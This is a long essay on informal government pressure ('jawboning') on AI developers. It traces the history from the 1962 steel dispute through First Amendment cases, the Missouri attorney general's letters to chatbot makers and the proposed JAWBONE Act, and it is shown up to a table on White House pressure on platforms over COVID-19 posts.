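# Informal government pressure on AI developers and its effect on their safety practice

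## What informal pressure is, and what counts as genuine safety practice

Jawboning is informal pressure from officials on a private company to do something they cannot, or do not want to, compel by law. For example, a president might criticise a firm by name, an agency head might phone its chief executive, or a senator might mention an investigation, and the company changes course without a new law or rule. In the United States, this has become one of the main ways the federal government deals with labs, meaning companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that develop the most capable AI models. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, as Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, so officials often have to ask labs for what they want.

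Informal government pressure can succeed or fail at making AI safer, regardless of whether it is lawful or proper. Judging its effect requires first defining what counts as pressure and what counts as safety.

### Defining jawboning

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith traced the word "jawboning" to a US price control office of the Second World War, whose officials had no legal authority over sellers and could only condemn them aloud. The Cato Institute's *Jawboning against Speech* retells that history and explains the name as a joking reference to the biblical Samson, who killed a thousand men with the jawbone of an ass.

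In *Against Jawboning* (2015), the law professor Derek Bambauer gave "jawboning" its standard academic meaning, which is threats and other informal measures that officials use at or beyond the edge of their authority. He later defined it, in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (2024), as "government enforcement through informal channels, where the underlying authority is in doubt". "Enforcement" means that the official wants obedience and is not merely offering an opinion. "In doubt" means that if the company refused and went to court, the official might well lose.

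The second half is a little too narrow for AI. Officials sometimes have the power to act but prefer not to use it, because a formal order would be slow, invite a lawsuit, or embarrass an administration that has promised not to regulate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Be Careful What You Ask For* notes that informal pressure can get the same result with less trouble. Genevieve Lakier draws a more useful boundary in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* by including actions that officials "either cannot or do not want to compel".

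Writers also disagree about whether the word "jawboning" should imply wrongdoing. The Cato Institute defines it as the use of official speech to compel private action "inappropriately", which makes it wrong by definition. Lakier points out that most informal pressure has always been treated as constitutional, and that some of it helps democracy by making powerful companies answer to public concerns. The neutral sense is better here because a definition that makes jawboning wrong rules out asking whether it ever does any good.

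### The steel dispute of 1962

The classic American case of informal pressure is the three-day dispute over steel prices in April 1962. That month, ten of the eleven major steel producers signed a labour contract that President John F. Kennedy's administration had helped to negotiate and had praised as non-inflationary. Four days later U.S. Steel, the largest producer, raised its prices by 3.5 per cent, about $6 a ton, and most of its competitors did the same within 48 hours. According to *JFK and Steel, Bush and Oil* (Bradford, 2008), Kennedy believed that the companies had broken a tacit bargain. He maintained that he had never asked for a promise on prices, because asking would have meant "passing over the line of propriety".

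President Kennedy had no power to set the price of steel. On 11 April, he opened *The President's News Conference* (1962) by calling the steel companies' price increases a "wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest". He then said that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were examining the companies' action, that the Defense Department was reviewing its purchasing, and that members of Congress were planning inquiries. Immediately afterward, he conceded that price decisions "are and ought to be freely and privately made". This is a clear example of informal pressure, because he acknowledged that the decision belonged to the companies just after naming the agencies that could make them regret it.

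The rest happened largely out of public view. Officials called board members of the steel companies that had not yet raised prices. FBI agents woke journalists at night to ask about a remark by a rival company's president. The Defense Department gave Lukens Steel, which had held its prices, an order for three submarines' worth of steel that it would normally have split among several suppliers. Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer whom Kennedy sent to negotiate, told Roger Blough, the head of U.S. Steel, that doing business in Washington would be extremely difficult after such a breach. In the heaviest step, recorded in N.Z. Press Association's *Steel Price Rises*, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, ordered a grand jury investigation into possible criminal violations of antitrust law. On 13 April Bethlehem Steel withdrew its increase, and U.S. Steel followed within hours.

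The pressure probably worked, but market competition helped. Inland Steel had publicly declined to raise its prices, and U.S. Steel could not hold a higher price while a competitor undercut it. A year later, Time's *Steel* reported strong evidence that the market would have defeated the increase even if the president had kept calm, since steelmakers had been quietly discounting by 1 to 5 per cent for much of the year. The same doubt applies to any safety measure that a lab adopts after a call from Washington, because the lab may have had its own reasons for adopting it.

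### From a private request to a signing ceremony

Official demands lie on a continuum, as the Cato Institute observes, and they vary in how specific they are and how severe the threat behind them is.

The mildest form of informal pressure is a private request, such as an official asking a lab to delay a launch, fix a weakness or share a test result. Often the official is just passing on useful information that the company doesn't have. But a request from a government carries more weight than one from a private person, and it may leave no written record. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in startups and has an interest in the matter, argues in *Jawboning Little Tech* that a small company may take a "suggestion" as an order because it can't risk finding out what happens if it refuses.

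Public criticism damages a company's reputation and shows customers and investors that it has an enemy in office. The hint of an investigation threatens more harm, because even an innocent company would have to pay lawyers, hand over files and take up its executives' time. Officials can carry out a threat to withhold contracts without proving anything to a judge, and the company can lose revenue at once. In 1962, for example, the Defense Department gave an order for submarine steel to Lukens instead of U.S. Steel, which had angered President Kennedy by raising prices.

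A pledge that companies sign at an official ceremony fits this ladder awkwardly, because nobody there makes a threat. On 29 September 2026 the heads of America's largest technology companies met at the White House for the launch of an AI accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Six companies signed, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. This is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by a company to a government that no law requires and no penalty backs. The pressure comes from the consequences of staying away and, afterwards, from the signature, which officials can cite whenever they are displeased with the company.

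### Who can press a lab

The pressure a request puts on a lab depends on the powers the person asking could use instead. Those powers differ a great deal among the several parts of the US government that deal with labs.

| Body | Dealings with labs | Power in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Convenes companies, seeks pledges, directs the agencies | Executive orders; the Defense Production Act, a law for steering private industry in the name of national defence |
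| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Tests advanced models | None of its own over a release |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Controls exports of sensitive technology | Licence requirements, with penalties for violation |
| Department of War (the Pentagon) | Buys and uses AI models | Giving, withholding or ending contracts |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Assesses what models can do in cyberattacks | Deciding which models count as especially capable under the June 2026 executive order |
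| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Advises on cyber defence | Directives that bind federal agencies, but not labs |
| Treasury Department | Coordinates work on software flaws with the AI industry | Financial sanctions; a leading role in reviewing foreign investment |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Polices unfair and deceptive business practices | Demands for documents and testimony; lawsuits |
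| Justice Department | Enforces antitrust and criminal law | Investigation and prosecution |
| Congress | Holds hearings, writes letters | Subpoenas and legislation |
| State attorneys general | Enforce state consumer protection law | Investigations and lawsuits |

The White House also has an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

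Expertise in AI models and power over them lie with different agencies. CAISI's job is to examine models, but it cannot stop one. Its operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, believes it needs $84 million a year for the tasks in the president's AI plan. The export bureau can cut off a model's foreign users, but judging AI safeguards was never its main job. Axios found labs negotiating with many agencies that were sometimes at odds with one another. A lab in that position has reason to satisfy the agency that can hurt it most, even if another agency understands the risk better.

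### What safety practice consists of

Officials' requests usually concern one of a few activities. A safety framework is a lab's written policy on dangerous capabilities. It states which capabilities the lab looks for, what level is too dangerous, and what the lab will do when a model reaches that level. In pre-release testing, government or outside experts examine a model before the public can use it. Labs also run their own tests.

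Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, watching for abusive accounts, and running safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past these safeguards. Incident reporting means telling a regulator or the public that something has gone wrong. Published documentation, often called a "system card", describes what a model can do, how the lab tested it, and the results.

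A lab can do each of these well, badly or just for show. A framework may set thresholds so high that no model will ever reach them, and a system card can run to hundreds of pages but leave out the most important result.

### Three tests of genuineness

A safety practice is genuine if it changes what a lab builds, tests or releases, reduces the risk it is meant to address, and lasts after the pressure ends. A symbolic commitment is a promise or visible procedure that a lab adopts without changing its conduct. A practice can meet some of the three conditions for being genuine and fail others, so it helps to test each condition separately on hypothetical cases.

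One test of a genuine safety measure is whether it changes a decision. Suppose a senator presses a lab to let outside experts test its next model for skill at cyberattacks, and the lab agrees. The experts receive the model on Monday, but the launch is on Thursday, the lab has already bought the advertising, and nobody who reads the experts' report has the authority to move the date. On Wednesday the experts find a serious flaw, and on Thursday the lab releases the model unchanged. The experts did test the model, but their findings had no effect on the release.

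A launch that goes ahead on schedule is weak evidence either way about whether the testing was genuine, because good testers sometimes find nothing wrong. A better question is which result would have stopped the release, and who would have stopped it. If the lab cannot answer, the procedure is probably symbolic. The same question applies to the September 2026 accord. Its signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but hiring an auditor does not in itself change any decision about a model, and Stan reports that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

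A genuine safety measure should also reduce the risk it names. Suppose officials fear that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The lab installs a safety classifier and announces that it blocks 98 of 100 harmful test questions, all of them plainly worded. When the same questions are asked using a jailbreak that anyone can find online, the model answers 58 of them, compared with 60 before the classifier was installed. The measure passes the test about decisions because the lab has changed its product, and it has some value because it stops some careless people. But it does almost nothing to stop the determined person the officials had in mind, and the 98 per cent figure does not reflect this.

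One test of genuine safety practice is whether it lasts once the pressure ends. Suppose an official publicly scolds a lab, and the lab responds by setting up a team of ten to report serious incidents to the government within three days. For some months the team sends useful reports. Then the official leaves office. A year later, the web page announcing the team is still up, but the team has two members and a new definition of "serious" that hardly any event meets.

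A safeguard does not have to be permanent to count as lasting. Dropping it or letting it weaken counts against a lab only if the risk remains and the lab has not found a better safeguard. The steel case shows how restraint can fade. A year to the day after U.S. Steel's announcement, Wheeling Steel raised selected prices by an average of $6 a ton. The White House was silent for 48 hours, Time reported, and then Kennedy protested against general increases while seeming to clear the way for selective ones. The restraint had lasted, at least on the official price lists, about as long as the president was willing to fight for it.

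None of these tests shows whether government pressure caused a lab to adopt a genuine safety measure. The lab might have planned the measure months before anyone in Washington called. Whether the pressure made a difference depends on what the lab would have done without it, which outsiders can seldom observe.

### Three borderline cases

Some official acts look informal but bind, and others look formal but work mainly as hints.

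In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted foreign access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 through a private "is-informed" letter, as Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod*. Such a letter notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Like jawboning, it is private and aimed at a single firm, but it falls outside the definition because it is legally binding. If officials then seek something in return for lifting it, beyond what export law lets them demand, that demand does meet the definition, because they are using the letter as a threat. On Bambauer's narrower wording, the letter itself might also qualify if the bureau's legal authority to use it this way were doubtful.

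An executive order that disclaims any force presents the reverse problem. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for labs to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It adds that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, takes the disclaimer as support for the administration's voluntary approach, though its subtitle refers to "mandatory implications".

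Both readings can be right. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and does not affect export controls, contracts or investigations. The order is voluntary in practice if a lab can decline the framework and expect no consequences, but it is jawboning if the lab expects trouble from another agency and officials are content to let it think so. Axios leaned towards the second view, judging that after the export controls on Anthropic's model, AI companies needed "to keep the government happy". Informal influence also reaches the White House from outside. In May, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described how a few last-minute calls had stopped a planned order that likewise claimed no mandatory authority.

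A subpoena is a formal demand that a court can enforce, but it can also serve as a warning. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, sued the FTC in February 2026 over demands for information that it considers burdensome and without basis in statute. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) treats those demands as jawboning, and the R Street Institute's *Four Simple Reforms to Address Government Jawboning and Protect Speech* proposes that Congress limit the FTC's ability to apply pressure through investigations.

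In such a case, it helps to ask whether the agency would still want the papers if the company had already given way on what officials dislike, because the form of the document will not settle the question. In 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee demanded production costs from twelve steel firms. According to The Press' *Steel Inquiry After Price Retreat* (1962), the companies were already retreating on prices, and some of the firms had never raised them. The senator therefore could not have been seeking a price cut from those firms.

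## When pressure is unlawful: persuasion, coercion and the right to sue

US law has no general rule against jawboning. The main limit is the First Amendment, which applies when officials use threats to suppress speech. Officials may persuade a company by arguing with it or asking it for something, but they may not coerce it by acting in a way that people would reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action. President Kennedy's threats to the steel companies in 1962 would have been hard to challenge under this rule, because he wanted to change their prices and not what anyone said. Most safety requests that officials make of labs would be hard to challenge for the same reason.

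### Bantam Books: a blacklist in Rhode Island

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to combat juvenile delinquency. The commission sent booksellers lists of books and magazines, 106 titles in all, that its members had voted unsuitable for minors, and thanked the booksellers for their cooperation in removing the titles. It also told them that the local police chief had the same list and that the attorney general would act against anyone who did not comply. Police officers visited some booksellers a few days later to find out what they had done. The commission had no power to prosecute anyone, but Lakier recounts that nearly all the booksellers took the titles off their shelves, often at once.

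Four publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court found no restraint on speech, because a bookseller could ignore the notices and defend the books in court if prosecuted. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". A shop that sells hundreds of titles loses little by dropping one, while an obscenity charge can ruin its reputation even if the jury acquits. The commission could therefore suppress books without having to prove its case at trial.

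The justices objected to the method because it was likely to suppress lawful books along with any unlawful ones. They did not ask whether any of the 106 titles was obscene, and they left officials free to give booksellers honest advice on how to comply with the law.

### Vullo: insurance for gun owners

The next major case came six decades later. Maria Vullo ran the New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members, and found that one policy illegally covered intentional crimes. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Thirteen days later, according to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. She allegedly told them her department would be less interested in their unrelated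 violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties with the NRA and consider the risk to their reputations.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, could be "reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" made to punish or suppress speech. The Court treated Vullo's alleged offer of leniency the same as a threat of punishment. It did not help her that the insurers had broken the law or that selling insurance is not speech, because her alleged purpose was to weaken the NRA's advocacy by going after its business partners.

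The justices had heard no evidence because the appeal concerned a motion to dismiss. The Court therefore assumed that the NRA's account was true and left the NRA to support it at trial (The Regulatory Review, *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case*, 2024).

### How courts tell a request from a threat

In *Bantam Books* the Court looked at the commission's authority, the wording of its notices and the booksellers' reaction. Lower courts have since built a four-part test from similar factors. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion in *Vullo*, called these factors "guideposts" and stressed that the question is whether someone could reasonably take the official's conduct as a threat.

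A few words in an official's letter can affect whether a court sees persuasion or a possible threat, as two cases from the same federal appeals court show. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who was one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, described both to a Senate committee in October 2025. In 1980 a New York City welfare official asked department stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on public assistance, and said their cooperation would be "a genuine public service". The court found only persuasion. In the later case, the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about an anti-gay billboard, noting that the company derived "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards there and asking it to contact his legal counsel. The court held that a jury could find an implied threat in this letter, although the borough president had no direct control over billboards,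 just as the welfare official had none over shops.

Volokh (2025) also draws on labour law. The Supreme Court has recognised that employees, because they depend on their employer, pick up hints that an outsider would miss. Companies may pick up hints from their regulators in the same way, so Volokh doubts that a standard disclaimer in an official's email would dispel a serious concern about coercion. Similarly, the disclaimer in the June 2026 executive order on AI would not excuse an official who then threatened a lab by phone.

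Threats of bad publicity are harder to classify. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop handling payments for a website that carried sex-related advertisements. His staff told the card companies that the tone of his coming press conference would change considerably if they cut ties with the site. The appeals court ruled against the sheriff but relied mainly on his hints of prosecution. Lakier would let officials criticise a company as harshly as they like, but would not let them offer to withhold criticism in exchange for compliance. On that view, a senator may denounce a lab's chatbot on television, but may not privately offer to cancel the interview if the lab changes the chatbot's answers.

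### Must the pressure be overwhelming?

Before *Vullo*, many courts asked how strong the pressure was. In *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984), a borough council had asked a bank to remove billboards from land the bank hoped to develop. The bank agreed, and its manager testified that it wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". But the appeals court found no coercion, because the council could at most threaten proceedings under a zoning rule it had not yet drafted. Other courts applied an even stricter test. In 2023, one held that threats must "overwhelm the private party" and essentially compel it to act.

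Lakier argues that *Vullo* ended this approach and replaced it with a categorical rule. Under that rule, an official who intentionally uses a threat or a promise to suppress speech violates the First Amendment, even if the threat is mild or the company ignores it. Lakier's main reason is practical. Informal pressure leaves little evidence, so judges can seldom measure how strong it was. And companies that carry other people's speech often give in to weak pressure, because they lose so little by dropping one speaker.

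Such a rule could frighten officials into silence. Vullo told the Supreme Court that a ruling for the NRA would "wreak havoc at all levels of government". Lakier replies that officials could still criticise, warn and advise, as long as they attach no penalty or reward. They might have to explain their reasons and the limits of their powers more carefully, which Lakier considers a healthy discipline.

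The opinion supports much of this reading. It equates leniency with punishment, treats the company's reaction as only one clue to whether pressure was coercive, and cites the Staten Island case with approval. However, the Court did not overrule *R.C. Maxwell* or similar cases. Vullo also had direct power to investigate the insurers and bring charges, so the justices did not need to decide whether a feeble threat from an official with little power is coercive. Lakier accepts that lower courts may read the decision narrowly, and Bambauer already reads it that way, as a case decided on procedural grounds.

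The disagreement matters because the largest labs could often withstand a hint from a single agency, and under the older test that would defeat their claim. The older test would also favor members of Congress. In 2023 an appeals court refused a preliminary injunction against Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had pressed Amazon over a book about COVID-19, partly on the ground that one senator could not use coercive power. Lakier would instead ask what the particular senator could do, such as call a hearing as chair of a committee.

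### Murthy: a case that failed on standing

Even when the government has made a clear threat, a federal court can grant a remedy only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires showing an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy.

Two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to restrict posts, including posts about COVID-19. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an injunction, an order controlling the officials' future conduct. They had to show that at least one platform would probably restrict at least one plaintiff's posts in response to pressure from at least one of the officials. Past removals counted only as evidence of what was likely to happen next.

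The evidence about the past was also weak. The lower courts had made no specific findings that a particular official's pressure caused a particular removal, and the platforms had their own reasons for restricting posts. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* highlights the majority's remark that there was no "concrete link" between the restrictions and the officials' conduct. An injunction might also have changed nothing, because the platforms could have kept enforcing the same policies by choice.

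In *Murthy*, the Court never decided whether the officials had coerced anyone, so it did not find the pressure lawful. But the ruling made such cases harder to bring. Although a threat can violate the First Amendment under *Vullo* even if it fails, *Murthy* requires a user who wants an injunction to show that the threat led the platform to restrict that user's own posts.

Lakier notes that a company that officials threaten directly does not face this problem, because its injury is the interference with its own choices. But such companies rarely sue. The NRA, not the insurers, sued Vullo, and Backpage, not the card companies, sued the sheriff. Labs are in much the same position, with the clearest right to sue but strong reasons to keep quiet. A user who notices that a chatbot now avoids a subject will seldom know that an official contacted the lab.

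### The Missouri letters

Apart from standing, the argument that an official has broken the First Amendment rule has four premises:

1. A government official acted, using the power of the office.
2. The official's target was speech that the First Amendment protects.
3. The official conveyed a threat, or offered a benefit that works like one.
4. The official's purpose was to punish or suppress that speech.

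In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, saying their chatbots had placed Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that Bailey threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices. He also demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking inputs to produce a curated answer, which could cover almost everything a lab writes about training a model.

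The first premise plainly holds, since Bailey wrote as attorney general. The third also holds, because he could investigate and sue under Missouri's consumer law, and answering his demand for documents would itself have been expensive. Bailey's own call for resistance to a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President" is evidence of his purpose. He also sent no letter to xAI, although its chatbot had recently called itself "MechaHitler", which makes it hard to believe that antisemitism was his main concern.

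Bailey's best defence is that companies advertise their chatbots as unbiased, and states may punish false advertising. But a ranking of presidents is a political judgement that cannot be shown to be false. The law professor Evelyn Douek told Platformer that the theory was "performatively ridiculous". Lakier added that the power to enforce consumer law does not let an attorney general threaten enforcement to change products' output about the president. This argument closely follows *Vullo*, in which real violations of insurance law did not excuse the alleged threats.

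Bailey may have wanted a more favorable answer about Trump, not just silence. In the *Chicago* law review article that sets out the categorical rule, Lakier argues that coerced speech is as unlawful as coerced silence, because the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. No court had yet ruled on jawboning to compel speech.

Any of the four companies would probably have had standing to sue, but they had little desire to fight. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not answer Platformer's questions. Missouri did not sue either, according to *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* by FIRE, a free-speech group. FIRE also points out that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal officials had violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms over their users' posts.

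### Is a model's output speech?

The second premise is the least settled. FIRE argues that AI is a medium of expression, and that the engineers who build a model and the people who prompt it practise a craft much as writers and directors do. On this view, officials who press a developer to change a model's answers are censoring people.

The natural objection is that nobody chose the words. OpenAI's engineers did not rank the presidents themselves and could not have predicted exactly what ChatGPT would write. Judges are already considering this issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the maker of a companion chatbot.

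One good reply is that developers choose how a model should handle political questions, through training and standing instructions, and those choices resemble an editor's. The other is that readers have an interest in receiving information that the government has not doctored. This second reply is especially strong against Bailey's letters, because he objected to the political content of an answer, and the damage to public debate is the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

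Whether computer code counts as speech is a separate issue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but allowed the law to restrict what the code does when a computer runs it. The reasoning in *Junger* fits an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, less well than it fits source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything. Officials usually worry about what a model can do, so the reasoning in *Corley* fits weights well.

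### A request to delay a release

Suppose a federal official phones a lab and asks it to hold back a new model for three weeks. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, and hospitals need time to fix their systems before criminals can use it.

An official may act without making a threat. Volokh discusses a close parallel, in which the police ask a newspaper to delay a story that would tip off suspects. He doubts that such a request would violate the First Amendment unless the context made it coercive. A lab would have an even weaker case, because software is less plainly speech than a newspaper story.

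Suppose the official adds that the Commerce Department will restrict the model's export if the lab refuses. That is coercion, and it would very probably be unconstitutional against a newspaper. But the lab still has to prove the fourth premise. The official wants to protect hospital computers, and would make the same demand about a model that had never produced an opinion on anything. The lab's lawyers could reply that a delay blocks everything the model would have written in those three weeks. A court could accept that and still conclude that the official was targeting the model's ability to break into computers, and that the lost speech was a side effect.

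The answer would change if the official wanted the model held back until after an election because of what it wrote about a candidate. The case would then resemble Bailey's letters. The First Amendment would also apply if the official were punishing the lab for criticising the administration, which is the kind of claim Anthropic brought against the Pentagon in 2026.

Otherwise the lab would need another legal ground, such as a claim that the agency had exceeded its powers or skipped a required procedure. Such claims have fared poorly in the past. In the 1970s the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, pressed the television networks to keep sex and violence off the air in the early evening. In 1976 a trial judge found that the commission had imposed a new policy without giving the public notice or a hearing. An appeals court set the ruling aside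 and sent the dispute to the FCC, which Lakier compares to setting a fox to guard a henhouse. The FCC cleared its former chairman in 1983.

A demand for safety measures can therefore be coercive, and can bypass every normal procedure, without breaking the First Amendment rule.

### The Missouri v. Biden consent decree

After *Murthy*, the case returned to the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, under its original name, *Missouri v. Biden*. In March 2026 the parties settled it through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge can enforce. The *Consent Decree* forbids the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA, the federal agency that advises on cyber defence, from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them remove or suppress protected speech.

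The decree is much narrower than that summary suggests. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. If an agency breaks it, the plaintiffs must give the agency at least 15 business days to investigate and fix the violation. The judge may then declare the offending statement void and order the agency to withdraw it, but may not impose a fine. Officials may still give platforms information and call a post wrong, as long as they do not add a threat.

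The settlement is also weak evidence of what courts would decide in a contested case, because by 2026 the government largely agreed with the people suing it. President Trump had already condemned the previous administration's conduct in an executive order, which the decree quotes at length, and two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take posts in the health agencies they were suing. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* reports that the Washington Post's editorial board was more hopeful, praising the decree as an example that future litigants could cite against the government. AI companies could use it only as an example, since it does not mention them and does not stop CISA from pressuring a lab.

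### The JAWBONE Act

A bill in the U.S. Senate would go much further. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* in June 2026. It would prohibit federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, a broadcaster, an online service or a provider of an AI system into taking a "content action". For an AI system, this means adding, altering or removing information that the system generates or provides, or limiting a person's interaction with it.

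To "coerce" means to take a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threaten such action, or imply that it is possible. Courts would weigh much the same factors as they do now, such as the official's tone and enforcement powers. They would also consider whether the message was private, whether it disclaimed legal force, and whether it led the company to act against its own policies.

Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for compensation, legal costs and a court order, but not for punitive damages. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The government would normally pay any award against an employee. These provisions fill a gap, because federal law already allows people to claim damages from state officials who violate the First Amendment but gives no equivalent claim against federal officials. A claim for damages can also rest on past harm, whereas the *Murthy*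 plaintiffs, who sought an injunction, had to show that future harm was likely.

The bill would also help plaintiffs get evidence. If the government asked a judge to dismiss a case for lack of standing, the judge could first give the plaintiff up to 30 days to obtain relevant documents, and could extend that once by up to 30 more. But Congress cannot abolish the constitutional requirement of standing, so a user would still have to connect an injury to something an official did.

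There are three exceptions, and the government would have to prove that one applied. The first covers lawful investigations and law enforcement that do not themselves violate the First Amendment. The second covers actions under a court's warrant. The third lets an agency give directions about its own official use of a system, so a department that has bought an AI model can tell the supplier how it wants the model to work there.

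The bill would also create a disclosure portal. At least every 120 days, agencies would send the White House science office their communications, including phone calls, with these companies about expression on the companies' services. The office would publish a searchable summary of each communication and identify any request for a content action. Companies could file complaints through the same website, and the office would pass valid ones to the agency's inspector general and congressional committees within 15 days.

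The bill would not cover all of the AI cases. Bailey's letters would fall outside it because he was a state official. A demand to delay a release would most likely fall outside it too, since holding back a whole model is not obviously the same as altering the information it provides. The bill could matter more for safeguards. If a federal official threatened a lab to make its model stop answering certain questions about viruses, that would be a demand to remove information, and the official's sincere belief that the answers were unprotected would be no defence. But the bill defines "information" as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so a court would still have to decide whether a model's answers qualify.

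The Senate Commerce Committee passed the bill on 16 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), which urged the full Senate to pass it quickly. The American Civil Liberties Union and FIRE had endorsed it in June. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) called some of the premises behind the bill "silly and nonsensical" but the law itself "not bad".

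One objection is that the bill could discourage useful warnings. "Unfavorable action" is broad, and a government scientist who has found a dangerous weakness in a model might stay silent rather than risk being sued. The drafters tried to limit this by telling courts to consider whether a message gave the company useful facts or helped it comply with the law. An earlier bill from Senator Rand Paul lacked this safeguard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* explains that it would have banned officials from even asking a provider to censor speech, which would have forbidden persuasion as well as coercion.

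The opposite objection, that the bill is too weak, seems stronger for AI. The bill promises that companies can complain without retaliation, but a lab that needs export licences and government contracts may not want to rely on that promise. Douek similarly said of the Missouri letters that the formal rule does not matter if companies have political reasons to appease officials. The portal would depend partly on officials reporting their own calls. It would also leave out classified information, and officials may well classify their most serious conversations with labs about what a model can do in a cyberattack.

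## What happened when governments pressed social media platforms

The federal campaign to pressure platforms is better documented than almost any other case of jawboning, because the *Murthy* lawsuit produced a record of more than 26,000 pages and congressional subpoenas later revealed the companies' internal emails. The companies often refused to remove particular posts. They were more willing to change their general rules, but many of those changes did not last.

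### Warnings about elections

The platforms were policing false posts long before the disputed contacts began. Facebook started checking misleading election claims and showing them to fewer people in 2016, and by January 2020 it was deleting false claims about COVID-19 cures. Early in the pandemic, it approached the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information, before the agency began alerting platforms to false posts.

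On elections, the FBI and CISA mostly passed on information. According to the Supreme Court majority, the FBI pointed out posts with false voting information and warned of foreign influence campaigns. CISA forwarded other people's complaints, usually adding that it would neither reward nor punish a company for its decision.

Government warnings could lead platforms to make mistakes even when no threat was attached. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI told platforms that Russia might leak hacked material, and some of them banned such material. That October, several platforms suppressed a newspaper story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate, because they believed it came from a Russian operation, but the laptop was genuine. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Election Interference* (2024), Republican staff accuse the FBI of "prebunking" a true story.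 Meetings with the FBI also gave Facebook political cover as well as information. The staff quote an internal Facebook message, sent during one of these meetings in July 2020, about what to tell Congress if it asked why the company had influenced the election: "we can say we have been meeting for YEARS with USG [the US government]".

### The White House and COVID-19

The White House was more demanding. It communicated mainly through Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, and Andy Slavitt, a senior adviser on COVID-19. The exchanges below come from Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in the Supreme Court and from the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), another report by Republican staff.

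| 2021 | What officials wanted | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Action on anti-vaccine books at Amazon | Stopped promoting such books within a week |
| March | Stronger action by Facebook against vaccine hesitancy | Promised to remove groups, pages and accounts that disproportionately promoted sensational claims about vaccine risks |
| April | An explanation of why Facebook had not removed a Tucker Carlson video questioning a vaccine | Said the video broke no rule requiring removal, and demoted it |
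| April | Removal of a meme comparing vaccines to asbestos | Objected that removal would intrude on free expression |
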